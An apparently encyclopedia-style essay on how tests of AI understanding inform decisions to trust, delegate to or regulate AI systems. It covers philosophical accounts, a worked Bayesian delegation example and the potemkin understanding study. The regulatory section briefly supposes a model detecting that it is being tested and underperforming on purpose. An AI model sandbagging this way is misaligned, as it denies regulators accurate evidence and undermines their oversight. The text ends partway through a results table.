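# Tests of understanding in AI systems and their use in deployment decisions

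## What does it mean to say that an AI system understands something?

A test of understanding in artificial intelligence (AI) is a procedure for finding out whether a system grasps its subject or merely produces output that looks right. Such tests have included exams, altered puzzles, requests for explanations and inspections of a system's inner workings. People usually want such a test because they face a deployment decision: whether to trust an answer, delegate a task (let the system act without a person checking each case), or permit a system's release or use. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who takes a perplexing case to an AI model and gets an intriguing diagnosis. The model may have scored 95% on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, but that gives her limited reassurance because she consulted it about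 an unusual case. She wants to know whether the model has grasped how the disease's causes, symptoms and treatments are related or is just repeating medical language.

Philosophers mostly start from the idea that to understand something is to see how its parts connect, and that understanding comes in degrees, but beyond that they disagree about what counts as understanding. *Machine understanding* (2026), a review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues from cognitive science, philosophy, computer science and psychology, sorts the competing accounts without choosing among them. It treats every claim about machine understanding as an answer to the question "Does S understand T?", where S is a system and T is what the system does or does not understand, such as a disease, a street map or a rule of law. Much of the confusion in public argument comes from leaving S, T or the meaning of "understand" unspecified.

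### Language models in brief

Many of the systems in dispute are large language models. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) briefly explains how they work. Developers take an enormous body of text (the training data, which now often includes images and other material) and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They then adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it computes, so that it assigns high probability to the token that comes next. The result is a function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token. Developers then train the model further on example answers and people's ratings, which changes the same weights. After that, ordinary use does not change the weights. A chat product that seems to remember a customer is storing notes elsewhere and adding them to the input.

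As a model processes an input, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers called activations. A representation is a pattern of activations that stands for something and affects what the model does. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses one that researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic. It becomes active when the input concerns the Golden Gate Bridge, including descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", text in several languages, and pictures. It emerged in training without anyone programming it. So the slogan that these systems "just predict the next word" correctly describes the training task but leaves open how a model carries it out. The model might tally which words tend to follow which, keep track of the thing the words describe, or do some of each.

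### Which system, which target

Chen and colleagues distinguish four things that S can be. A base system is a technique or a class of models, such as language models in general. A trained system is one finished model, such as GPT-4. An embedded system is a trained model with access to resources while it runs, such as a search engine or a person's step-by-step instructions. A distributed system is the whole combination, such as the model and the person together, and it may understand something even if neither does alone. Engineers draw a similar line when they separate a model from its "harness", which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines as the code wrapped around the model that builds its prompts, calls its tools and keeps track of its state.

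Results can change a lot when S changes and the model stays the same. Lin cites GeneGPT, which connects an OpenAI model to the databases of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information. It scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. A laboratory deciding whether to use GeneGPT would be misled by a verdict on the model alone, because it would be using the model and databases together, even if one doubts that looking up a gene amounts to understanding genomics.

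A person working with a model can also perform worse than the model alone. In a 2024 randomized trial that Lin describes, GPT-4 working alone beat physicians with conventional resources by 16 percentage points on diagnostic reasoning. Physicians who could use GPT-4 beat that same control group by only 2 points, a difference that could be due to chance. A follow-up trial used the same cases and scoring, but the physician and the model assessed each case independently, and the model then wrote a synthesis of the two assessments. Accuracy rose to between 82% and 85%, compared with 75% with conventional resources. A hospital that wants to know whether "the AI" understands diagnosis therefore has to specify whether it means the model alone or the combination of model, physicians and procedure used on the ward. In some commercial products, even the model is hard to identify because, as Chen and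 colleagues note, what looks like one model may route each query to one of several.

The target, T, matters just as much. "Language" can mean English grammar, the meanings of words, or the situations that people use words to describe. In *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?*, Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2026) separate shallow understanding, which covers how words go together and what a sentence roughly means, from deep understanding, which requires a mental model of the situation. They base this distinction on the brain, where the regions that specialize in language respond as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a plausible sentence about walking a dog. They infer that these regions track how people talk, while other parts of the brain process what people are talking about. They regard early text-only models like GPT-2, from 2019, as the clearest artificial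 case of shallow understanding. GPT-2 largely understood English if T is the patterns of English sentences, but the case is much weaker if T is the things those sentences describe, such as a dog. These conclusions don't automatically apply to current models, which train on far more than text, and Casto and colleagues concede that the boundary between shallow and deep understanding is hard to draw even for the older ones.

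A claim of understanding also has a scope, the range of cases and conditions of use over which it is meant to hold. The claim that a system understands contract law is broader than the claim that it understands standard English residential leases, and evidence for the narrower claim may provide no support for the broader one.

### Use, prediction and experience

Functional understanding is the ability to use information about a subject correctly across a range of tasks. Lin defines it in nearly those words and holds that current language models have a good deal of it in bounded domains. The definition descends from Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use. On this view, a person understands "bottle" when she can use the word appropriately in different settings, whether or not she has a particular picture or symbol in her head. Chen and colleagues call such accounts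 ability-based because the accounts locate understanding in what the system does. This definition appeals to people making decisions because they can observe behaviour. Its weakness is that any test covers finitely many tasks, so somebody has to judge how far the ability extends beyond them.

Predictive understanding is the ability to anticipate how the target behaves, including how it would behave if something were different. The usual formula, from the philosopher James Woodward, is that someone who understands a system can answer "what if things had been different?" questions about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) illustrates this with car mechanics, who can make sense of engines they have never encountered and say how a change in one part will or will not affect the others. A novice driver may know to pull over when the temperature gauge enters the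 red, but that rule, though true and useful, doesn't help the driver work out what a stuck thermostat would do.

A second line of thought connects understanding to prediction through compression. In *Understanding as Compression*, Wilkenfeld recalls a fellow graduate student who memorized an entire logic proof for an exam and would have been lost if he had forgotten even a trivial step in the middle. An experienced logician instead remembers a few essentials and knows how to rebuild the rest. Wilkenfeld proposes that understanding is this ability. On his account, one person understands something better than another to the extent that she can generate more information of a kind useful in the context from an accurate and smaller representation. The standard varies with the context, so a student may understand logic well enough to pass a course but not well enough to chair a logic programme.

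The link with prediction is that whatever one can predict one need not store. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, put this in terms of description length. Let D be a set of data, M a model of it, and L the number of bits needed to write something down. The model compresses the data if

$$L(M) + L(D \mid M) < L(D)$$

that is, if writing down the model, plus whatever the model fails to predict, takes less space than writing down the raw data. Johannes Kepler's three laws did this for the decades of planetary observations that Tycho Brahe had recorded. But a stenographer could also have shrunk Brahe's catalogue, by copying it in shorthand, and would have learned nothing about planets. For that reason Queloz and Beckmann reject the identity that Wilkenfeld defends and call compression the "shadow" of understanding. A system can even compress noise, as *A Model of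 Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out, in which case it has found a short description of nothing real. The objection seems right, and it has a practical side: a small or elegant model is a reason to expect good predictions on new cases, and one still has to check the predictions.

Phenomenal understanding requires conscious experience, such as the felt grasp of a point. Bourget (2015), in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, considers a person with no colour vision, who may believe that ripe tomatoes are red without grasping it. He argues that the missing experience explains this failure better than the inferences the person is unable to draw. His *A Phenomenal Theory of Grasping and Understanding* opens with a more everyday example, that everyone knows life is short but few people fully grasp it. The philosopher Henk de Regt has argued that the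 feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. People routinely feel that they understand how a helicopter stays up until somebody asks them to explain. De Regt's argument is a reason not to rely on the "aha!" feeling as a guide, but it is a weaker objection to Bourget, whose claim concerns experience of the subject matter itself. Chen and colleagues count experience as a possible extra requirement on top of other accounts and observe that there is no widely accepted way of measuring it, which leaves open whether a deployment decision could ever depend on it.

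Two more ideas cut across these definitions. On the internal-model account, understanding consists in having inner states that mirror the structure of the subject and guide behaviour. Queloz and Beckmann trace it to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who in 1943 described thought as working with internal models whose relations resemble those of the thing modelled. Chen and colleagues call such accounts model-based. The condition about guiding behaviour matters, because a structure that merely sits there does no work: if brain scans showed that a man's neurons encoded Newton's law of gravitation, and he kept misapplying the law, few people would credit him with understanding it. (For language models, whose many parallel mechanisms may disagree, Queloz and Beckmann propose a more specific version that turns on sound circuitry in control of the output.)

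The other idea is that understanding requires a suitable causal history, or etiology. Suppose an image classifier sorts certain pictures into "class 949". On this view, the class is about strawberries because its training pictures showed strawberries and the people who labelled them meant strawberries. Philosophers disagree over how much history matters even for humans. Jonathan Kvanvig imagines a reader whose dyslexia happens to turn the errors in a history book into truths, and holds that the reader could still come to understand the period. Duncan Pritchard holds that understanding must come from a reliable source. A language model is connected to strawberries through people who wrote about them. That connection becomes less direct when developers train the model on text that other models produced, even if the text improves performance.

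### A table and a formula

Chen and colleagues test the accounts on two toy programs. Each takes a number of seconds and returns how far an object falls in that time. LOOK-UP holds a table of observed distances for a finite list of times. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where d is the distance, g the acceleration due to gravity and t the time. The formula ignores air resistance, so LOOK-UP can be more accurate for times in its table. On one assessment, LOOK-UP answers 83% of the questions correctly and EQUATION 76%. An imaginary Dr Benchmark concludes that LOOK-UP has the deeper understanding of falling objects, but Dr Decode, who has looked inside both programs, prefers EQUATION.

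| Account | Place in Chen and colleagues' framework | Which program ranks higher |
|---|---|---|
| Functional, judged by this assessment alone | Ability-based | LOOK-UP |
| Functional, judged on new times as well | Ability-based | EQUATION |
| Predictive | Ability-based; a hybrid in Wilkenfeld's version | EQUATION |
| Internal-model | Model-based | EQUATION |
| Causal history | Added requirement | Depends on where each program came from |
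| Phenomenal | Added requirement | No ranking |

The functional definition appears twice because its verdict reverses when the scope changes. Suppose, for simplicity, that LOOK-UP is right whenever a time is in its table and wrong otherwise. Its 83% is then the share of exam questions whose times were in the table. If the table lists only whole seconds, LOOK-UP has no answer for 2.5 seconds, while the formula gives about 30.6 metres. On an exam made up entirely of unlisted times, LOOK-UP would score zero, and EQUATION would still score about 76% if air resistance mattered about as much as before. LOOK-UP is still the better choice for someone who will only ask about listed times, and that person can ignore the question of understanding.

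Woodward's questions separate the programs further. If the object fell on the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, changing g in EQUATION's formula would give the answer for every t, while nothing in LOOK-UP's table would help. But EQUATION's formula can't predict how a feather would fall through air, because it has no term for air resistance. Its predictive understanding covers objects falling in a vacuum or near-vacuum, so saying that it understands "falling objects" claims too much. The programs also differ in compression. LOOK-UP's table gets longer with every observation, whereas EQUATION needs one short line however many observations come in, plus corrections for cases where air resistance makes the formula inaccurate.

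On the internal-model account, EQUATION would have the better understanding even if the two programs gave identical answers on an exam, because it explicitly represents how distance depends on time. The historical account gives a less clear result. If LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements, they tie it directly to real objects falling through air, so it might count as understanding that narrow target. The example doesn't specify where EQUATION came from. The phenomenal definition offers no ready way to tell the programs apart. The closest Chen and colleagues come is an analogy with John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a man who answers messages in Chinese by following a rule book.

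### Evidence that constitutes understanding and evidence that indicates it

Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode agree on every fact about the two programs but disagree about how a test score relates to understanding. Dr Benchmark thinks doing well on the test is at least part of what understanding is. Dr Decode thinks the score is only evidence of understanding, as a cough is evidence of an infection, and that examining the program's internal workings can show the score to be misleading.

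Chen and colleagues extend this disagreement to four hypothetical scientists who ask whether an AI system understands anxiety. Dr M has decoded the system's internal layers and found states that correspond to key features of anxiety. Dr A points to excellent benchmark results. Dr E cites the system's training and its interactions in the world, and Dr P offers an account of whether and how it experiences anxiety. If their findings conflict, more experiments of the same types will not settle whose finding takes precedence, because each scientist is answering a different question. On the internal-model account, Dr M has direct evidence of understanding, provided that the decoding is sound and the states affect what the system does, while Dr A has only indirect evidence that such states exist. On the functional definition, Dr A's evidence is direct and Dr M's is indirect.

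Even then, Dr A's position is harder to defend than it sounds, because people who report a benchmark result are almost always claiming an ability that extends beyond the questions tested. Under the functional definition, a test score is a sample of understanding, while under the internal-model account it is indirect evidence that could have other causes. Asking more, and more varied, questions improves the sample. It may do little to show that an internal model produced the answers, since a large enough look-up table would also answer correctly.

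Chen and colleagues write that whether a clinic may deploy an AI therapist, or an AI psychiatrist authorized to prescribe medication for anxiety, could depend on which of the four scientists the regulator listens to. They compare this situation with earlier disputes over algorithmic fairness, in which people who accepted the same figures reached opposite conclusions because they defined fairness differently.

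Queloz and Beckmann argue that people developed the concept of understanding as a proxy for robust competence, the ability to keep succeeding when conditions change. Nobody can watch a pilot or a surgeon through every possible emergency, so people probe for understanding instead by asking for the principle behind a procedure or posing a difficult case. If they are right, a test of understanding supports a deployment decision through two inferences, the first from the test result to understanding and the second from understanding to success on untried cases. Long experience with human beings supports both inferences. Chen and colleagues warn that the assumptions behind the first may not hold for AI systems, in which case trust based on them could be misplaced.

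## When can a test of understanding change a deployment decision?

A test can yield true information about a system without changing what anyone should do. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a primer on probability for physicians, illustrates this with typical angina, chest pain that overexertion reliably brings on. A man with this history has about a 90% chance of coronary artery disease. An abnormal exercise test raises the figure to 98% and a normal one lowers it to 76%, but most physicians would start treatment even at 76%. The primer therefore advises ordering a test only when the result could change what the physician does. Similarly, Zhang and Esposito (2026) prove in *Reliability of AI Agents* that when a company monitors an AI system in use, a finding has no value exactly when the best repair is the same under every finding.

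A test of understanding bears on a deployment decision only if at least one possible result would change that decision, so it makes sense to ask beforehand what one would do after a pass and after a fail. *From More to Better* (2026) recommends that product teams give each evaluation a clear role. A test of one debugging skill may only help developers find something to fix, whereas a rare but damaging failure may block a launch even if average quality has improved.

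### What each kind of decision requires

Someone deciding whether to trust an answer needs to know how likely that particular answer is to be right. The system's average accuracy is only a starting point, since the system may do much worse on unusual questions. But often the person can check the answer directly, which makes testing the system less important. For example, a mathematician with a computer-checked proof doesn't need to know whether the model that wrote it understood the theorem.

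When people delegate a task to an AI system, they no longer check each case, so they need to know how often it succeeds across the cases it will actually face, including unforeseen kinds, and how it fails. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates consistency (whether repeated runs under identical conditions give the same result), robustness (whether performance declines gradually or collapses when conditions change), predictability (whether the system can recognize when it is likely to fail) and safety (how bad the failures are). It argues that making a system more capable doesn't automatically improve any of these. Suppose two systems each succeed on 96% of cases. If one passes the remaining 4% to a person and the other gets them wrong without warning, only the first may be fit for the job.

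A regulatory threshold applies to many systems, most of which the regulator will never observe in use. The regulator therefore needs to know how the test sorts all the systems developers submit, including those trained with the test in mind. Users' stakes also differ, so a single pass mark will be too strict for some and too lax for others. Some thresholds work in the opposite direction, and evidence of understanding triggers restrictions. If a rule imposes extra controls on models that understand how to make a pathogen more dangerous, the more serious mistake is to miss a model that does understand, which could happen if the model detects that it is being tested and underperforms.

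### The delegation rule

Suppose that a correct action gains B, an error costs L, and leaving the task undone gains and costs nothing. A system that succeeds with probability p is then worth pB − (1 − p)L per case on average. This is positive when

$$p > \frac{L}{B+L}$$

The primer uses the same formula for treating a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain, but replaces L with the harm of treating someone who doesn't have the disease and B with the benefit of treating someone who does. The resulting threshold can be very low. When a patient with a suspected blood clot in the lung is allergic to the agents that the definitive test requires, many physicians say they would start blood thinners at a 5% to 10% chance of a clot. That makes sense if the benefit of treating a patient who has a clot is 9 to 19 times the harm of treating one who doesn't.

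A model could in principle apply the rule to its own answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that exam questions for language models state a confidence target t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds t. At a target of 0.95, the penalty is 19 points. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier training method that failed to make models behave differently at different targets, and presents a replacement meant to fix this.

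A delegation decision with B = 1 and L = 19 requires an accuracy of 0.95. Suppose the system is equally likely to be one of two types. A structure-tracking system follows the real dependencies in its domain and gets 98% of novel cases right. A shortcut system relies on surface cues and gets 80% right. Without further evidence, the expected accuracy is 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.89, which is too low to justify delegation.

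Suppose there is a test that 90% of structure-tracking systems pass. Its false-pass rate, the share of shortcut systems that pass anyway, is 20%. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a system which passes is a structure-tracking one is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2} \approx 0.818$$

and its expected accuracy is 0.818 × 0.98 + 0.182 × 0.80, or about 0.947. The answer is still no. If the false-pass rate is 10%, the probability of a structure-tracking system after a pass rises to 0.9 and the expected accuracy to 0.962, and the answer becomes yes.

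The false-pass rate matters so much because delegating to a shortcut system loses five times as much as delegating to a structure-tracking system gains. The loss is 3.00 per case, and the gain is 0.98 − 0.02 × 19 = 0.60. If the two types are equally common, a pass therefore has to be more than five times as likely from a structure-tracking system as from a shortcut system to justify delegation. If 90% of structure-tracking systems pass, the false-pass rate has to be below 18%. At a false-pass rate of 20%, even a test that every structure-tracking system passed would only bring the expected accuracy to exactly 0.95, the break-even point. At a false-pass rate of 10%, a pass would justify delegation even if the test failed almost half of the structure-tracking systems.

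The more common shortcut systems are, the lower the false-pass rate has to be. If only 30% of candidates track structure, it has to be below about 8%. This is a particular problem for regulators, because a published threshold gives developers a reason to produce systems that pass whether or not they track structure.

None of this makes the test with the 20% false-pass rate useless. With different stakes, the same results can change the decision:

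| Cost of an error (B = 1) | Bar | Before the test (0.89) | After a pass (0.947) | After a fail (0.82) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | Delegate | Delegate | Delegate |
| 5 | 0.83 | Delegate | Delegate | Don't delegate |
| 10 | 0.91 | Don't delegate | Delegate | Don't delegate |
| 19 | 0.95 | Don't delegate | Don't delegate | Don't delegate |

The test changes the decision only in the middle two rows. When an error costs 5, the company would delegate by default but refuses if the system fails the test. When an error costs 10, it would refuse by default but delegates if the system passes. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) established the same pattern for medicine by deriving two threshold probabilities of disease. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test only in between.

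The rule as stated assumes that the alternative to delegating is worth zero, which is often false. If a person would otherwise handle the cases, at the same stakes and no extra expense, the system only has to be more accurate than the person. If that person is right 93% of the time, an expected accuracy of 0.947 is enough, so a pass on the weaker test does justify delegation even when the loss from an error is 19. The rule also considers only average accuracy, which doesn't show the risk of many errors occurring together. An expected accuracy of 0.962 includes a one-in-ten chance that the company has picked a shortcut system, which will make ten times as many errors as the other type on every batch of novel cases. A company that would survive scattered errors but not a run of them should require a higher expected accuracy than the formula gives, or start with a small batch.

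### Estimating the false-pass rate

The example assumes its false-pass rates. To estimate a real one, an evaluator could collect systems that took the test before deployment and then handled many new cases, and calculate the share of those that did badly on the new cases that had passed the test. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) argues for judging leaderboards in a similar way, by how well a ranking on the test predicts the ranking on cases outside it. It suggests starting with a random split of the same benchmark, but treats this as the weakest check, because poor agreement between two halves of one exam is strong evidence against the leaderboard but good agreement is uninformative.

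The records this requires are scarce. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of common-sense tests, describes the relationship between academic benchmark scores and usefulness in practice as relatively unmapped. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that companies may be unable to recover information about failures, operating conditions and how much a system was used if nobody collected it from the start.

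Medicine has decades of experience measuring error rates, and estimates for a single test can vary widely. The primer lists 13 studies of how well CT scans detect the spread of lung cancer within the chest, with false-positive rates ranging from 2% to 54%. One common source of error is an easy comparison group. When the people without the disease are healthy volunteers, false positives look rarer than they will be among actual patients. The equivalent for AI would be to validate a test of understanding on old, weak models, when a buyer needs to know how often the test passes a capable model with good shortcuts.

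Selective follow-up causes a different error. Doctors are more likely to order the definitive test after an abnormal result on the first one, which inflates both the measured false-positive rate and the measured true-positive rate. If companies deploy only the systems that pass, the error is extreme, because every bad system with a record of later performance will have passed. To avoid this, somebody would also have to follow some of the systems that fail, perhaps by running them on live cases without acting on their output.

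Sample size may be the hardest constraint. If 2 of 20 known shortcut systems passed a test, the best estimate of the false-pass rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. The true rate could therefore be low enough for a pass to justify delegation, or too high. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below the 18% in the example, an evaluator would need to test about 16 shortcut systems and see none pass. Even that figure assumes the systems are independent, but many models share training data or descend from the same parent.

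### The view that reliability is enough

This procedure does not need the word "understanding". The two types could simply be called A and B, and several philosophers would favor dropping the word. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Krishnan argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want it as a means to something else, such as justified decisions or freedom from discrimination. They can often pursue those ends directly. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, explains how this works in Krishnan's two main cases. A decision-maker can be justified in believing a system's output if the process behind it is reliable enough, and an auditor can detect discrimination from the distribution of outcomes without looking inside the model.

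Buijsman places the philosopher Alex John London in the same camp. London's 2019 argument starts from medicine, where treatments have often worked long before anyone knew why. Clinicians prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and after half a century of use, it is still uncertain how lithium stabilizes mood. Plausible explanations have also led to harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, and they gave it up only after trials showed they were wrong. If patients are better off with a well-tested drug that nobody can explain than with a well-explained one that works less well, London sees no reason to hold software to a different standard.

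These arguments concern whether *people* need to understand the system, not whether the system understands its subject. The look-up table for falling objects, for example, is perfectly transparent but has very little understanding of them. Still, if enough reliability makes it unnecessary to know how a system works, it should also make it unnecessary to know whether its internal processes count as understanding. Queloz and Beckmann call people who draw this conclusion "indifferentists" and cite Krishnan as an example.

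Buijsman also objects that a system's accuracy doesn't determine the accuracy of the decisions people make with it. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time without help and 53.9% of the time with help from a system that was 86% accurate, largely because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements. Dell'Acqua found the opposite problem among 181 professional recruiters. Those with an 85% accurate assistant did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort. This is a good reason to measure the person and the system together, but it doesn't support the idea that the system itself has to understand anything. Someone who thinks reliability is enough could accept the objection and measure how reliable the person and system are together.

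### The reintroduction argument

Queloz and Beckmann reply that anyone who has to separate trustworthy from untrustworthy answers in novel cases will end up using the concept of understanding under another name. They return to the example of the doctor with a puzzling case and an intriguing AI diagnosis, and suppose that she decides to do without the concept.

She could describe the model mathematically, as a function that turns text into probabilities. That is correct, but it applies equally to a brilliant diagnosis and a ludicrous one. She could call it pattern-matching, but then she has to distinguish matching based on the causes of disease from matching based on the wording of case reports, which is very close to the distinction between understanding and parroting. So she turns to the model's track record. Shortcuts could have produced its benchmark score. Real-world results on similar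 cases would be better, but which cases count as similar depends on what is causing the patient's illness, and that is what she asked the model to find out.

On this argument, she needs some feature of the process that persists from past cases to this one. Queloz and Beckmann consider the obvious candidates. She might ask whether the output would change if the causes of the disease changed, whether the model would still succeed if irrelevant details of the case changed, whether the diagnosis fits what the model says about complications and treatment, or whether the model has compressed its many cases into a rule. Philosophers have proposed each of these as an account of understanding.

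The argument succeeds against anyone who thinks a score alone can justify trust in a case unlike those that produced it. Even the worked example depends on the difference between structure-tracking and shortcut systems, and renaming them A and B would only hide what distinguishes them. Some reliability theorists have in effect conceded the point. Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, defends "computational reliabilism", and Buijsman notes that this view counts expert knowledge of the domain among the signs of reliability. On this view, a program that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces could do well on a technical accuracy test and still be unreliable, because experts have no reason to think that faces indicate criminality. Calling the program unreliable for that reason is a judgement about whether its patterns follow the structure of the domain.

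The claim that practitioners *cannot avoid* the question is too strong, however. The doctor can order a laboratory test for the disease that the model named, and a positive result would confirm the diagnosis without any theory of the model. Even if the argument shows that the property matters, it doesn't show that anyone can detect it with a false-pass rate below 18%.

### Where a track record suffices and where it runs out

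For many tasks, the reliability-only view leads to the right decision. Suppose again that the candidate is one of the two types of system, but that the company can try it on 50 real cases, drawn at random from those it will later handle, and check every result. A structure-tracking system will make about one error and a shortcut system about ten. If the company accepts any system with three errors or fewer, it will accept about 98% of structure-tracking systems and fewer than 1% of shortcut systems. This trial separates the two types far better than either version of the test of understanding. Sorting invoices and transcribing calls may well be tasks of this kind, because there are many cases, next month's resemble last month's, and someone can easily check whether the system was right.

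Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, give an example of why it helps to measure the relevant property directly. They examined whether the results of seven laboratory tests on chemical compounds settled the result of an eighth, for a different kind of toxicity. Of the groups of compounds with identical results on the seven tests, 97.9% included both compounds that tested toxic on the eighth and compounds that did not. Deciding by the majority result in each group produced wrong decisions for 1.19% of compounds, and running the eighth test wherever the evidence was unclear cut this to 0.027%. The extra testing was worthwhile only if one test cost less than about 1.2% of the cost of a wrong decision. Mansouri and Arai also show that no further analysis of the original seven results could have supplied the missing information. Likewise, if two AI models have identical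 benchmark records but would behave differently on the ward, a hospital can't tell them apart by recalculating statistics from those records.

Direct measurement is not feasible when the failures that matter are rare. To establish with 95% confidence that a system errs less than once in 10,000 cases, evaluators need to test it on roughly 30,000 cases and see no errors. A hospital might collect that many routine scans, but not that many cases of a disease it sees twice a year.

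Records also go out of date. Zhang and Esposito studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews, using 2,611 recordings scored by human reviewers. They estimate that after about five weeks, uncertainty about the agent's reliability had grown as large as the biggest change they observed around any of its updates. The estimate is imprecise and reflects a few sudden shifts, but some of the change happened between the company's logged updates. The scores also depended on the reviewer. Two reviewers of the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, more than the agent's improvement of 0.53 over five months.

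Using a system can invalidate its track record. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than competing models, and that rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent those patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the predictions to decide who needed intensive care would have taken away from patients with asthma the treatment that made the predictions accurate. London correctly responds that the network was fine for predicting deaths under existing practice and that nobody had validated it for anything else. But someone had to know why patients with asthma survived more often to see that deciding who needed intensive care was a different use, and more accurate predictions under existing practice would not have shown them the reason.

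Recent, ordinary systems can also behave differently from what their records suggest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes error-prone models that had achieved benchmark scores similar to those of more reliable ones. It also describes a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses. A test of understanding is most valuable when the next cases will differ from the recorded ones and nobody can easily check the answers, but these conditions also make it hardest to find out whether the test works. The best available evidence would come from past cases that were new to other systems at the time and whose outcomes are now known. Evaluators could then check whether the systems that had passed the test did better on those cases than the systems that had failed it.

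## Does passing an exam written for people show understanding?

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the test that lawyers in the United States take before they can practise. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-4 also scored 86.4% on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects, which put it near the estimated level of human experts. The bar exam result is hard to dismiss because a person who passes usually understands a good deal of law, though few people would let a model represent them in court on that basis. Whether passing also shows understanding in a model depends on why it is good evidence of understanding in people.

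### Why exams work for people

An exam contains a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a subject, so a student could in principle answer every exam question correctly and be wrong about everything else. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this rarely happens because people misunderstand things in only a few, systematic ways. Somebody who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, rather than 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question exposes the mistake.

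Their formal version starts with X, the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples of it. An interpretation is a function f: X → {0, 1} that assigns 1 to the strings it treats as valid and 0 to the others. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. Let F_h be the set of interpretations that people might have and F_l the set that language models might have. A keystone set S is a minimal set of strings such that

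$$f \in F_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \ \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^*$$

In other words, any person who gets every item in S right has the correct interpretation.

Suppose people misunderstand haiku in only two ways, by expecting 5-8-5 syllables or by accepting any three-line poem. A single 5-8-5 poem is then a keystone, because people with either misunderstanding would accept it and people who understand haiku would reject it. A model could reject that poem and still accept one with lines of 5, 7 and 6 syllables. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

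"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" concludes that keystones, which are sets of questions that people can answer correctly only if they understand a concept, are a valid test for language models if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the exam would still work if models made quite different mistakes from people, as long as it caught those mistakes. An evaluator therefore needs to know which errors the exam misses, and differences between models and people matter only as a reason to expect such errors.

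Even if the assumption about misunderstandings is false, the score still predicts how the model will do on more questions of the same kind. A model that answers 95% of a random sample of exam questions correctly should answer about 95% of another random sample from the same source correctly. Only predictions about other tasks depend on the assumption.

The account idealizes people somewhat. Some students do pass exams by rote, like the one who memorized an entire logic proof, and Queloz and Beckmann list preventing this among the challenges of exam design. Mancoridis and colleagues also don't give a way to prove that a particular set of questions is a keystone. It seems more accurate to say that exams for people have a tolerably low false-pass rate because examiners have learned from generations of students' mistakes. Examiners have had only a few years to learn from the mistakes of language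 models, which may also have been trained on more past exams than any student has read.

### The potemkin study

To look for these gaps, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to define a concept, which is one of the simplest kinds of exam question. They then set three tasks that anyone who could define the concept should be able to do. The model had to classify examples as genuine or not, generate a new example under given constraints, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit the concept. The 32 concepts came from literary techniques (such as slant rhyme), game theory (such as Pareto optimality) and psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy). Economics PhD students supplied the game theory examples. For the biases, behavioural scientists labelled 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

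The seven models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The table shows how often they failed at each task when their definition was correct.

| Model | Classify, as published | Classify, plain error rate | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 0.57 | 0.285 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.265 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
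| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.285 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.235 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Overall | 0.55 | 0.275 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

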